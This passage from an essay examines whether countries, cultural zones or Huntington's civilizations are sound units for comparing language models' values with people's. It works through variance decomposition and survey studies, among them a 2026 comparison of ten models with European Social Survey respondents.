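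The nation is still a useful category. AlKhamissi and colleagues want to keep it as "one layer among many", beside local, religious and diasporic ties, and they expect it to remain necessary for regulation and for some comparisons. States settle some matters for everyone on their territory. If someone in Amman asks a model at what age people may marry, the country is the right unit because Jordanian law sets the age. If she asks whether her parents should have a say in whom she marries, the law does not settle the question, and the average opinion in her country shows what many people around her think, but not what she thinks.

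## How much do values differ between countries, and how much within them?

According to *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016), a country can stand in for a culture if its people differ little from one another and a great deal from people elsewhere. If that were true of Jordan, the national average would be a good guide to what one woman in Amman thinks. Researchers have measured both kinds of difference for decades. They mostly agree that people in the same country differ widely, but some conclude that nations are poor units of culture and others that they are excellent ones.

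### Splitting the variance

Variance is the usual measure of how much people differ. It is the average of everyone's squared distance from the mean, and it splits into two parts that add up exactly:

total variance = variance between countries + variance within countries

Suppose three people in one country rate a practice 2, 4 and 6, and three people in another rate it 4, 6 and 8. The overall mean is 5 and the total variance is 22 ÷ 6, or about 3.67. The national averages are 4 and 6, each 1 away from the overall mean, so the variance between countries is 1. Within each country, the ratings differ from the national average by 2, 0 and 2, so the variance within countries is 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.67. About 27% of the total variance is therefore between the countries and 73% within them.

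The between-country share is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries)

The intraclass correlation is 0 if all countries have the same average answer, and 1 if answers differ between countries but not within them. It gets its name because it is also the correlation between the answers of two people picked at random from the same country. Statisticians also say that country "explains" this share of the variance. They mean that knowing someone's country reduces the squared error of a guess at their answer by that share, not that the country caused the answer.

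Random error in people's answers lowers the ICC, because almost all of it counts as variance within countries. Someone who misreads a question, or who would have answered differently the next day, makes their country look more divided than it is. If half the total variance were error of this kind, a measured ICC of 0.15 would correspond to 0.30 in people's real opinions. The ICC also doesn't measure how large the differences are. Even if nearly everyone on earth rates kindness highly, 15% of the small remaining variance could lie between countries and 85% within them.

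### Eighty percent within countries

Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that had measured people's values with the framework of Geert Hofstede, whose dimensions Luther and Brown later used to question language models. They analysed four dimensions:

- power distance, or how far less powerful people accept inequality as normal
- individualism
- masculinity, Hofstede's name for putting competition and success above care and quality of life
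- uncertainty avoidance, or how nervous unclear and unpredictable situations make people

On these dimensions, about 16% to 21% of the variance lay between countries, and 79% to 84% within them.

Earlier estimates were mostly lower. Hofstede reported in 1980 that country accounted for 4.2% of the variance in his respondents' answers, and Gerhart and Fang got between 1% and 7% when they re-analysed his data in 2005. Steel and Taras put the figure at 10% to 30% in a 2010 meta-analysis. Part of the spread probably comes from random error, which is larger in answers to a single question than in scores built from several.

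The 80% of variation that Taras and colleagues found within countries is variation among sample averages, though it is often cited as variation among individuals. A study of 200 Korean clerks, for example, would enter their analysis as one number. If the samples had been drawn at random from each country's population, averaging would have cancelled most of the differences among people, and country would have accounted for far more than a fifth of the variation. Samples from the same country must therefore have differed systematically.

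Some of those differences are real, because one researcher questioned students and another questioned managers. Others may come from the studies themselves, which used eight different instruments and their variants over several decades. Taras and colleagues put all the scores on a common scale to reduce this problem, but they still list it as a threat to their results. They also counted the Arab countries, Scandinavia and the former Soviet republics as one country each among their 32, so a difference between Estonians and Uzbeks would count as a difference within one country. These faults inflate the within-country share, but using averages instead of individuals reduces it. The figure of "about 80%" is therefore rough, though no estimate they cite puts most of the variance between countries.

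They also sorted the samples in other ways, including by occupation. Seven occupational categories, from manual worker to top manager, captured about half of the variance in power distance, far more than country did. Occupation captured less of the variance in masculinity than country did (12.8% against 18.5%), but the comparison favours country because sorting people into 32 groups tends to capture more variance than sorting them into seven. On a statistic that allows for the number of groups, occupation scored 18.3 and country 6.2. Age and gender captured very little variance on any dimension.

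Several societal conditions, including economic freedom, corruption and long-term unemployment, also do better than country on that statistic. But each is a score for an entire country in a given period, so a researcher who sorts samples by economic freedom is still grouping whole countries together. This suggests that there are fewer kinds of country than there are countries, but it is not evidence that countries are unimportant.

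A further analysis supported the same conclusion. The number of groups that best separated the samples was at most eight on any dimension. For individualism it was four, and the groups followed personal and national wealth, with richer people more individualist. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. Their data are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because the data include no individual lawyers to compare. They also limit the suggestion to values in Hofstede's sense, and say that the country may be the best unit for language, customs and artifacts.

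### What people agree on everywhere

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how much people share values within and across countries, using three datasets that measured values differently. The first covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, who answered the Schwartz Value Survey. The second covered representative samples from 19 European countries, totaling 42,359 people, who answered the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how much each briefly described person is like them. The third was the World Values Survey, with 84,887 people in 62 countries.

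They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Values connected with autonomy, competence and closeness to other people ranked high everywhere, and people broadly agreed on their importance. Only conformity values showed the pattern one would expect if each nation had its own shared outlook.

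Two habits of survey respondents could have produced this result artificially. People may compare themselves with their neighbours, so someone of average obedience for a very obedient country reports being average, and the data don't show the difference between countries. People in some countries may also choose the ends of a rating scale more often, whatever the question. Fischer and Schwartz tested both explanations and ruled them out.

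Their result, unlike the 80% figure, helps show where the choice of unit matters. If people nearly everywhere give autonomy and closeness a high priority, the choice hardly matters for those values, and a developer could aim at them without deciding between Jordan and Finland. It matters for what people dispute. Several of the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map concern such disputes, and two of them, on authority and obedience, are close to conformity. A model's distance from a country on that map therefore reflects a selection of topics on which countries tend to differ, and doesn't measure how far apart their values are overall.

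### The defence of nations

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, defend the nation as a unit of analysis. They do not dispute that compatriots differ, but they argue that culture is by definition collective, so research that focuses on differences among individuals contradicts the concept of culture. Similarly, linguists can describe a Glaswegian accent even though no two people in Glasgow pronounce every vowel alike.

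On this view, averaging is the right way to identify a culture. Any one answer mixes what a person has absorbed from their society with passing moods, personal history and error. Averaging over many people cancels the random part and leaves the central tendency, an effect that Akaliyski and colleagues call the "miracle of aggregation". They compare a national culture to a gravitational field that draws the people who grow up in it into orbit around that central tendency. In their account, religion, class and region also influence people, but the resulting subcultures vary only within the limits of the national culture.

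They support this with data from the World Values Survey. Individuals' values form concentric circles around their nation's centre. When they averaged respondents by town or subnational region, most of the variation among those averages was between nations. When they plotted groups from five large countries, the groups clustered by nation. Once they knew someone's nation, knowing the person's ethnic, linguistic or religious group, or their position in other social categories, added almost nothing.

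Welzel has a stake in the question because the map that most AI researchers use bears his name, and he was a vice-president of the World Values Survey Association when it announced the paper in *Nationology* (2021). The findings rest on public data, so his stake is no reason to dismiss them.

Even if culture is collective by definition, that doesn't show that nations are the right groups to use, since villages, trade unions and the Catholic Church are collective too. The claim that other groups add little is better evidence for using nations, but how much a group seems to add depends on the order of the calculation. Nation and religion overlap, since most Thais are Buddhists and most Poles are Catholics. Suppose that nation alone explains 15% of the variance in some value, religion alone explains 8%, and the two together explain 16%. Religion then adds only 1 point to nation, while nation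 adds 8 points to religion. Nation is the better single category in this example, but "adds 1 point" makes religion look much less informative than it is. The finding therefore weakens the case for replacing nations with ethnic or religious groups, but nationality is still not a good guide to any one person, because neither nation nor religion explains the other 84% of the variance.

The image of gravity also implies that nations make people alike. The survey patterns fit this, and Taras and colleagues, though critics, describe how it could happen. Schools, media and political institutions have mostly operated within national borders, and for most of history most people stayed within them too. But the patterns would look much the same if people in a country were alike because they were about equally rich, or because like-minded people had chosen to form a state. In many former colonies, officials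 drew the borders with little regard for who lived there. The British created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience, and Taras and colleagues argue that in such places tribal history often outweighs national institutions.

In *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* (2024), Minkov, Vignoles and five others, among them Akaliyski and Welzel, restated the defence in a more modest form. They distinguish two research traditions with different purposes. Cross-cultural psychologists study individual minds and how culture shapes them, while comparative culturologists, their name for Hofstede's successors, study societies. Culturologists' dimensions are bundles of national statistics that vary together across countries, and these need not correspond to any trait in individuals. For example, countries with many secular people may also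 have many people who sign petitions, even if the secular people and the petition-signers in each country are mostly different people. Minkov and colleagues conclude that the two fields can't validate their measures by the same methods, and that neither should impose its methods on the other.

On that view, Hofstede's dimensions do not describe individuals at all, so the complaint that they describe individuals badly no longer applies. But the view also creates a problem for AI research. Nguyen and Ahmad place each language model on a map as if it were a society, using axes built from country averages. A developer who used such a map to decide how a model should answer one Jordanian user would be applying a measure of societies to a person, which defenders of these measures advise against.

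### How both sides can be right

A made-up questionnaire that scores everyone on respect for authority shows how the same data can support both sides of the debate. The world average is 50 and the total variance is 100, so a typical person lies about 10 points from the average. The ICC is 0.15, so 15 units of the variance lie between countries and 85 within them. Scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

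The standard deviation between countries is √15, or 3.9 points. If two countries clearly differ, with one a standard deviation above the average of all countries and the other a standard deviation below, their averages are 53.9 and 46.1. The difference between two people picked at random, one from each country, averages 7.7 points, but its standard deviation is √(85 + 85), or 13 points. In about 28% of such pairs, the person from the more deferential country is the less deferential of the two.

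Then pick 50 people at random from each country and compare the averages of the two groups. Averaging over 50 people divides the variance within countries by 50, from 85 to 1.7. The chance that the two groups come out in the wrong order falls to roughly one in 75,000. If researchers drew many groups of 50 from many countries, the share of the variance among the group averages that lay between countries would be

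15 ÷ (15 + 85/50) = 15 ÷ 16.7 ≈ 90%

Country accounts for 15% of the differences among people and 90% of the differences among groups of 50. Both figures are accurate, and people's values are the same in both cases.

The second figure needs careful interpretation because averaging can make even a weak influence look dominant. If only 2% of the variance lay between countries, the same calculation with groups of 1,000 people would give 95%. So the finding that nations account for most of the variation among large groups shows little about how strongly nationality affects individuals. But real towns are not random samples of a country, since each has its own history and mix of residents. If towns in the same country differed greatly from one another, those differences would have remained after averaging and kept the nation's share low. Akaliyski and colleagues found a high share, which is evidence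 that towns and regions resemble their own country more than they resemble places abroad.

Town averages are not evidence about divisions that run through every town. Most towns contain both lawyers and construction workers, so averaging over a whole town cancels the differences between the two occupations, along with the noise. Suppose that 15 of every 100 units of variance in values lie between countries and 85 lie within them. If 15 of those 85 lie between occupations, occupation accounts for as much variance as nationality. The country's share of the variance between group averages then depends on how a researcher forms the groups.

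| What the researcher compares | Calculation | Share of variance between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 15 ÷ 100 | 15% |
| Groups of 50 random people from one country | 15 ÷ (15 + 85/50) | 90% |
| Groups of 50 from one town, if 5 units lie between towns | 15 ÷ (15 + 5 + 80/50) | 69% |
| Groups of 50 from one country and one occupation | 15 ÷ (15 + 15 + 70/50) | 48% |

This probably explains much of the disagreement between the two camps. Akaliyski and colleagues averaged people by place, which hides differences in occupation and class. Taras and colleagues worked with samples that often consisted of one kind of person, such as students or managers, which makes those differences visible. Both worked with averages, so the dispute is not quite one between individuals and groups, as it is commonly described. They also disagree about what averaging removes. Akaliyski and colleagues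 describe it as noise and arbitrary variation. Some of it is, but their description also counts a Jordanian atheist's considered disagreement with her neighbours as noise.

### How close thirty countries are to ten models

None of this research concerned AI. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) applied the question of countries and social groups to language models in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They used the eleventh round of the European Social Survey, which covered 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. Its questions were about trust, politics, climate change, European unification and the rights of gay people, and included a 21-question version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

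They put the same questions in English to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. (Two of the ten are the same Mistral model at different reasoning settings.) The prompts named no country. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its most frequent answer counted. They kept the 45 questions that all ten models had answered. For each person and each question, they computed

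alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of options

and averaged over the questions. A person who chooses 2 on a five-point scale where the model chooses 4 gets 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

On average, Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians furthest away, with a gap of 0.09 between them. The widest gap on any single social variable was smaller, at about 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims. The next widest was 0.04, between people who felt financially comfortable and those who struggled most. Men and women differed by 0.01. People with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs were closer to the models.

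Wightman and colleagues then tried to predict each person's alignment score, testing their predictions on people whose data they had held back. Country alone explained 7.3% of the variance for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. For every model, country explained at least about as much as 15 social variables combined, including education, income, occupation, religion and generation. Country and the social variables together explained considerably more than either did alone, between 27.8% and 42.8%, but this still left more than half of the variance unexplained for every model.

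Different mixes of people, such as Sweden's larger share of secular graduates, do not account for most of the gaps between countries in how close their people are to the models. Wightman and colleagues tested this by reweighting the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social make-up, giving more weight to people who were unusual for their own country but common in the survey as a whole. The spread of the country averages shrank by between 1% and 15%, depending on the model, and for six of the ten models the change was too small to distinguish from zero. However, the reweighting evened out religious denomination, which has the largest social gap, less well than the other variables, so religion may account for more of the difference between countries than the result suggests.

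Wightman and colleagues also found that the social divisions looked much the same across Europe. Letting the effects of education or religion differ by country barely improved their predictions. Earlier studies of human values that they cite had conflicting results. Miles and Yeh found that the effects of demographic traits on values vary a good deal by country, but Vilar, Liu and Gouveia found that culture hardly alters the effects of age and gender.

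On the 21 questions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire alone, country explained a much smaller share than on the full set for the GPT and DeepSeek models and the two Mistral Medium settings, and much less than the social variables did. Country remained far ahead only for Claude Opus 4.6. The questionnaire asks about general aims in life, such as security or independence, whereas the full set includes disputes such as whether European unification has gone too far. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to the full set may largely reflect a country's political climate and its media. They don't conclude that the questionnaire alone is a better test. Two people may both value security and still want opposite policies, and on a test limited to abstract values, the same model would appear to serve them equally well.

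### Closeness to a model is not a value

The European figures of 15% to 22% do not confirm the 16% to 21% that Taras and colleagues found, because Wightman and colleagues split the variance in how close people are to a particular model, not the variance in values. Either share can be large when the other is close to zero.

Suppose everyone in one country answers 1 on a five-point question and everyone in another answers 5, so all the variance in opinion lies between the countries. If a model answers 3, it is two steps away from every person in both countries and everyone has an alignment score of 0.6, so there are no differences in alignment for country to explain. If the model answers 5 instead, people in the first country score 0.2 and people in the second score 1, so country explains all the variance in alignment, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

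The European results show this effect. Country's share was nearly four times as large for Claude Opus 4.6 as for Mistral Large, even though both models were compared with the same people's answers. Mistral Large tends to choose the middle of the scale, as the model in the example did at first. Each score also averages over 45 questions, which cancels some of the random error in single answers, just as averaging over people does. These percentages are good evidence about who is close to today's models, but they don't establish how much of the variation in Europeans' values is between countries.

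All comparisons between countries, including those that favour nations, are open to a further doubt. People in different places may understand the same question differently, in which case part of the measured gap between countries reflects that difference in understanding. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis by Alemán and Woods, which found that the value scales of the World Values Survey were not comparable enough for comparing countries outside advanced post-industrial democracies. That finding bears on the evidence of Akaliyski and colleagues, and on nearly every study that measures a model's distance from a country such as Jordan. The Portrait Values Questionnaire has a better record of comparability within Europe.

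### Serving a person and describing a society

Someone who asks a model how Bulgarians and Swedes differ on European unification wants a description of two societies. National averages are suited to answering that question, preferably with the spread of opinion around them, even though many Swedes are more sceptical than many Bulgarians. Findings by Akaliyski and colleagues support this use. With enough respondents, a country's average is stable, and its towns and regions mostly fall near it.

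For a person who asks a model for advice about her own life, by contrast, the large variance within countries matters most. In the made-up questionnaire, a developer who knew nothing about a user and guessed the world average of 50 would typically be off by 10 points. Knowing her country would reduce the error to √85, or 9.2 points, an improvement of 8%. A product that adopted the average opinions of each user's country would hardly match most users better than one that used the world average, but it would give them the impression that it had taken their background into account.

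An ICC is an average over all countries, so the gain from matching by nation is greater for countries far from the world average. The gain also depends on where the model starts. Suppose a model's default answers correspond to a score of 65, and it is used in the country whose average is about 46. Its average squared distance from the people there is 85 + 19², or 446. Moving the default to that country's average would cut this to 85, while moving it to the world average of 50 would cut it to 85 + 4², or 101. The move to the world average therefore achieves about 96% of the improvement, and developers could make it without knowing where any user lives.

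## Are civilizations or cultural zones better units than countries?

If a developer can learn little about a user from her country, a larger unit might be nearly as informative, and a company could maintain eight versions of a model more easily than 190. Many of the larger units in use go back to Samuel Huntington, either directly or through the cultural zones on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

### Huntington's civilizations

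Huntington (1993), in *The Clash of Civilizations?*, argued that after the Cold War the main conflicts in world politics would be between nations and groups from different civilizations. States would remain the most powerful actors, but culture would replace ideology and economics as the main source of conflict. He listed seven or eight major civilizations, since he was unsure about the last:

- Western
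- Confucian
- Japanese
- Islamic
- Hindu
- Slavic-Orthodox
- Latin American
- African

Huntington defines a civilization as the broadest cultural grouping short of humanity itself. Its members share objective features such as language, history, religion, customs and institutions, and they also identify with it. A village in southern Italy may differ from one in the north, but they share an Italian culture that sets them apart from German villages. Italians and Germans in turn share features that set them apart from Arabs and Chinese.

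One of Huntington's six reasons for expecting civilizations to clash was that their people hold different values. He thought they disagree about their relationship to God, about marriage and family life, and about how individuals should relate to their group and their state. He also thought they give different weight to liberty and authority, and to equality and hierarchy. He believed these differences took centuries to form and would not soon disappear. If he was right, these differences should show up when people in different places ask a model about marriage, family or obedience.

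Huntington's forecast of conflict could be wrong even if this claim about values is right, and the reverse. He wrote that differences do not necessarily mean conflict. Peoples with opposite values can live peacefully if they are on different continents, and sharing values does not stop two peoples from fighting over a river. Counting wars would therefore test the forecast but reveal little about whether "Islamic" or "Confucian" is a good unit for comparing a model's values with people's. Judging those units requires evidence about what people think.

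Huntington's definition of a civilization doesn't settle which one a person belongs to. He first writes that Arabs are not part of any broader cultural entity and constitute a civilization, but in the next paragraph he lists Arab, Turkic and Malay as three subdivisions of Islam. A developer using the definition could therefore assign a Moroccan to either an Arab or an Islamic civilization.

Huntington's borders also cut through states. He thought the most important dividing line in Europe might be the eastern edge of Western Christianity in 1500. It follows Russia's present borders with Finland and the Baltic states, then cuts through Belarus and Ukraine, separating Ukraine's more Catholic west from its Orthodox east. Further south, it separates Transylvania from the rest of Romania. The cultural zones on the Inglehart–Welzel map, by contrast, consist of whole countries, so all Ukrainians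 are in the same zone.

### How Inglehart and Baker drew the zones

In *Does Latin America Exist?*, Inglehart and Carballo (1997) asked whether Latin America is a coherent cultural region or an arbitrary geographic expression, and asked the same about Confucian culture. The main sceptics they had in mind were rational choice theorists, who mostly assume that people in the same situation will make the same choices whatever their culture, and modernization theorists, who expect the differences between regions to fade as poorer countries develop.

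Inglehart and Baker took up the second disagreement in *Modernization, cultural change, and the persistence of traditional values* (2000), using surveys from 65 societies. According to the sociologist Bonikowski's *Cross-national interaction and cultural similarity* (2010), they plotted countries by their average answers, then drew boundaries around groups of them, following a modified version of Huntington's list. They split Huntington's West into Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe and the English-speaking countries. They put Japan in a Confucian zone with China and South Korea, although Huntington had called it a separate civilization.

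The survey answers therefore determine each country's position on the map, but not the boundaries between zones. Inglehart and Baker did test their boundaries, by predicting each country's position from its economic output, workforce make-up and level of schooling, then checking whether knowing the zone improved the prediction. It did, and they took this as evidence that the zones are valid. The result also counts against the modernization theorists, because it suggests that equally developed countries in different zones still differ.

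Bonikowski objects that the test is close to circular, because the boundaries were drawn around countries that were already near one another on the map. Even if dots were scattered at random, loops drawn around neighboring dots would predict where the dots are. The objection is weaker where the zones follow Huntington, who based his list on religion and history rather than on these survey scores, and stronger where they depart from him, as when they divide the West and move Japan.

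Bonikowski also objects that the zones use inconsistent criteria. "Confucian" refers to a philosophy, "Orthodox" to a religion, "Latin America" to a place and "English-speaking" to a language. With so many criteria to choose from, a label is easy to find for any cluster of countries. For example, Germany, Japan, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria could be grouped as allies in the Second World War. Inglehart and Baker drew another boundary around the former communist countries, which cuts across three of their zones by including Orthodox Bulgaria, Confucian China and Catholic Poland. A single criterion applied to every country fits the clusters much worse. Grouping by language family would put Finland with Hungary, although they are at opposite ends of the horizontal axis, and grouping by region would put Sweden with Poland.

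The zones have also changed since 2000. *The Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map (2020)*, a preliminary map from the World Values Survey, has an "African-Islamic" zone that merges two of Huntington's civilizations. It includes mainly Christian countries such as Zambia and Zimbabwe as well as Jordan and Saudi Arabia. It also includes Turkey, which is in a South Asian zone with India in Bonikowski's chart of the earlier zones. A developer who matched a model to Turkey's zone would have matched it partly to Indian opinion under the earlier scheme and partly to Jordanian opinion under the later one, regardless of what Turks themselves thought.

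### Do the zones fit the survey answers?

To check the zones without drawing boundaries by hand, Bonikowski used an algorithm to group 19 countries by how close together they were on the map. The algorithm joins the two most similar countries, then keeps merging the most similar groups. He stopped it at eight groups, to match the number of zones, and ran it separately on survey data from 1990 and 2000.

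In 1990 three of the eight groups matched a cultural zone. One of them, made up of Sweden, Finland and Germany, corresponds to Protestant Europe. The other two matches mean little because each group contained only one country, the United States in one and Nigeria in the other. China, Japan and South Korea were in three different groups, and so were the three countries from Catholic Europe. By 2000 only the United States still matched. China had moved toward traditional values and was in a group with India and Poland.

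Bonikowski asks how civilizations that supposedly formed about 2,000 years ago could lose their clear boundaries in ten years. He thinks it more likely that the zones were a product of the analysis and happened to fit the data reasonably well at one point in time. The World Values Survey, however, describes the relative positions of countries and zones as "astoundingly stable" since the early 1980s.

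The two claims conflict less than they seem to. When 19 countries form eight groups, the average group has fewer than two and a half members, so a small shift in one country can change several groups while most countries stay roughly where they were. Bonikowski's result is therefore weak evidence that whole cultures changed within a decade, but better evidence that there are no clear gaps between the zones. This matters to developers because they have to decide which countries belong to which zone before they can make a model match any zone.

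Bonikowski then tested the criteria behind the zones one at a time. The 19 countries form 171 pairs, and for each pair he recorded whether they shared a religious tradition, a language family, a region or a former empire. Every country appears in 18 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. He allowed for this by shuffling the countries many times to see how strong a pattern could arise by chance.

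Countries that shared a religion, language family or region were not significantly more alike in 1990, 1995 or 2000. Countries that had belonged to the same empire were significantly more alike in all but one of the models. But the four criteria together accounted for only 3.5% to 9.9% of the variation in similarity between pairs of countries.

Similar national income and similar religiosity (how religious people are, whatever their faith) together accounted for much more, between 26% and 43%. So a devout Catholic country may be closer on the map to a devout country of another faith than to a secular Catholic one. This result is partly circular, because one of the ten questions used to make the map is about how important God is in the respondent's life.

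Bonikowski attributes the weak results to the fact that countries alike on one criterion can differ on another. Poland and Argentina are both mainly Catholic, but Poland borders Orthodox Russia, and contact between neighbours may offset any effect of a shared religion. He found that countries that traded more with each other, or belonged to more of the same intergovernmental organisations, tended to have more similar values. This evidence is less consistent than the evidence on income and religiosity. When he included all the factors at once, trade was significant only in 1990 and shared membership only in 2000.

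Turkey is the only overwhelmingly Muslim country among the 19 in the sample, and none is Arab, so these tests can't establish whether Huntington's Islamic civilization is a coherent group. With so few countries, the tests could also miss a moderate effect of religion.

The finding about empires gives Huntington some support. He noted that his line through Europe coincides, in the Balkans, with the old boundary between the Habsburg and Ottoman empires, and that the peoples to the east and south of it had lived under Ottoman or Russian rule. If empires leave similar values behind, the line may mark a real difference, though one due more to government than to religion. A developer who took the finding seriously would group countries by their former rulers, which neither Huntington nor the mapmakers do.

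### What averages leave out of a comparison between countries

All of these tests use distances on the map, so they depend on how well the map measures similarity. De Benedictis, Rondinelli and Vinciotti (2021), in *The network structure of cultural distances*, give an example of two different countries that would have a distance of zero because their averages are identical. In both, half the people believe in God and half trust other people, but the believers are the ones who trust others in one country and the ones who don't in the other. Knowing that someone believes in God would therefore lead to opposite predictions about whether they trust others, depending on the country.

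They applied this idea to 54 countries, using answers given from 2010 to 2014 to the ten questions behind the map. For each country, they estimated a network showing which answers depend on which others. They then measured the distance between countries by differences in both these networks and the answers themselves. These distances had a correlation of 0.61 with the map's, so either measure accounts for about 37% (0.61²) of the variation in the other. By the new measure, the countries were more varied than the map suggests.

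Most of the disagreement with the original map comes from the networks. When De Benedictis and colleagues compared countries on the answers alone, the result was close to that map. Countries in the same zone may therefore give similar answers on average while their people combine those answers in different ways. A model that matched the zone's averages could still incorrectly predict how a user's beliefs relate to each other.

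Averaging also makes the world look simpler than it is. The two axes captured 71% of the variation among the 54 national averages, but only 39% of the variation among individuals in Tao and colleagues' calculation. The two figures come from different sets of countries and years, so the comparison is rough. *Does Latin America exist?*, a later version of the 1997 study with data from over 90 societies, reports "an astonishingly high degree of constraint", meaning roughly that some values can be predicted from others. This suggests that a few axes can summarise many questions, but it does not support drawing borders between zones, because values could go together in the same way everywhere.

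### Why a zone cannot explain more than its countries

Suppose that every zone consists of whole countries. A person's distance from the world average then has three parts: from the person to the country's average, from there to the zone's average, and from there to the world's. Squaring these and averaging over everyone gives

total variance = variance between zones + variance between countries in the same zone + variance within countries

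Squaring a sum also produces products of its different parts, but these cancel because people's deviations from their country's average add up to zero, and so do countries' deviations from their zone's average if each country is weighted by population.

The share of the variance that each unit explains is then

share explained by zone = variance between zones ÷ total variance

share explained by country = (variance between zones + variance between countries in the same zone) ÷ total variance

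Variance is never negative, so the country's share is at least as large as the zone's, however anyone draws the zones. The two are equal only if all the countries in each zone have the same average.

Four small countries, with three people in each, show how much can be lost. The people rate a practice from 1 to 10.

| Zone | Country | Ratings | Country's average | Zone's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
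| East | A | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 5 |
| East | B | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 5 |
| West | C | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 7 |
| West | D | 6, 8, 10 | 8 | 7 |

The overall average is 6. The variance is 1 between zones, 1 between countries in the same zone, and 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.67, within countries, for a total of about 4.67. Country covers the first two parts, so it explains 2 ÷ 4.67, or 43% of the variance, and zone explains 1 ÷ 4.67, or 21%. Countries B and C gave identical answers, but a developer who matched models to zones would give them different models.

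The objection that a country's people differ too much for its average to represent them applies at least as strongly to zones. Taras and colleagues found that country accounted for about 16% to 21% of the variance in their samples. If they had merged the countries into larger zones, that share could only have stayed the same or fallen.

The proof does not cover civilizations as Huntington described them, because some of his borders run through countries. If Catholic and Orthodox Ukrainians differ on some question, sorting them by civilization would show a difference that is lost in the Ukrainian average. But a researcher would need to know each person's religion or home region to do this, and could then use that information directly, without assuming that Catholic Ukrainians share a civilization with Portugal.

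### When a zone's average is useful

These formulas assume that every country's average is known, but researchers have little or no data for some countries. A zone can help in those cases. In the previous section's made-up questionnaire on respect for authority, 15 units of variance lie between countries and 85 within them. Suppose that 9 of those 15 lie between zones and 6 between countries in the same zone.

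Guessing the world average for a country that nobody has surveyed gives an average squared error of 15. Guessing the zone's average instead cuts the error to 6, if that average is well known. Interviewing n randomly chosen people in the country gives an error of 85 ÷ n, so 15 interviews are enough to do better than the zone's average. The World Values Survey interviews at least 1,000 people in each country, according to De Benedictis and colleagues, and 1,000 random respondents would give an error of 0.085. The zone's average is therefore a good substitute only for countries with almost no survey data.

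A researcher with a small survey can also combine the two, giving the country's own result a weight of

6 ÷ (6 + 85/n)

and the zone's average the rest. With 30 interviews, the country's own result gets 68% of the weight. With 1,000 it gets about 99%, and the zone hardly matters any more.

Grouping similar countries could help with missing answers. Tao and colleagues left out five countries because answers were missing, but they could have filled the gaps with averages from similar countries. However, the gaps may not be random. If interviewers skip a question about homosexuality in the places where it is most sensitive, the neighbouring countries where they did ask it may be poor guides to the missing answers.

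Knowing an individual user's zone helps a developer very little. In the same example, it reduces the developer's typical error from 10 points to √(85 + 6), or 9.5, while knowing the user's country reduces it to 9.2.

A company may still want only a few versions of its model, because each one costs money to build and test. It could use an algorithm to find the eight groups of countries that differ least internally on the questions it cares about. The best such grouping would fit at least as well as any other set of eight, so the company has no reason to use Huntington's groups or the zones on the map. Bonikowski's results suggest that it would have to regroup the countries after each round of surveys. It might also find that the groups follow wealth more than tradition, as Taras and colleagues found for individualism.

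### East and West in writing about AI

Some writers on AI also think in blocs of this kind. In *Technocultural Pluralism*, Osoba (2020) applies Huntington's thesis to technology. He defines a technoculture as a technology ecosystem and the culture around it. He proposes that a "technocultural cold war" over regulation has already begun, and that the world is unlikely to settle on a single AI technoculture soon.

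The evidence includes a map of the social media platforms popular in each country in about 2016. Osoba finds that the groups on the map align closely with Huntington's fault lines. Visible groups include the West (Western Europe, the United States and Australia), China, Eastern Europe, Japan, and a combined Islamic and Hindu sphere.

The platform groups match Huntington's civilizations less closely than that suggests. Huntington separates Islamic from Hindu civilization and Latin America from the West, but North and South Americans used the same set of platforms and differed only in how much they used each one. China's group, which used WeChat and Sina Weibo, may be due in large part to the Chinese government. Osoba cites the end of Google's and Facebook's operations in China as an example of the effect regulatory barriers can have.

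Most of the argument is about law. Attitudes to privacy shape privacy law, which determines what data companies can collect and move across borders. Those data then shape the AI systems trained on them. The European Union's data protection regulation gives individuals control over their data, whereas Osoba describes a Chinese precedent for communal control in the name of public welfare. Several governments also restrict the export of data about their citizens. Osoba's examples include the European Union, China, Russia, Nigeria, South Korea and Indonesia, which belong to at least four of Huntington's civilizations.

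Legal ideas also spread between places, as when California adopted parts of the European approach to privacy. Osoba therefore replaces civilizations with "policy spheres of influence", which may be countries, states such as California and Texas, or unions such as the European Union. These are jurisdictions, and the paper gives better reasons for using them than for using civilizations.

Osoba calls the prediction of lasting pluralism "less-than-ironclad", and later tests of language models' values give it little support. Nguyen and Ahmad, for instance, found Chinese models in the same half of the map as American ones. But these tests measured answers to questionnaires, so they do not rule out the differences in law and data that Osoba describes, or differences in what models refuse to discuss.

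Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, draws a sharper contrast between East and West in his essay *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*. He traces Silicon Valley's belief in the sovereign individual to the Judeo-Christian West, and a Chinese idea of the person as part of a collective to Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist thought. To illustrate the two views, he quotes an early OpenAI mission statement that AI should extend "individual human wills" and a 2023 statement by China's internet regulator that the output of generative AI should embody "core socialist values". He concedes that the contrast risks "reductive essentialism".

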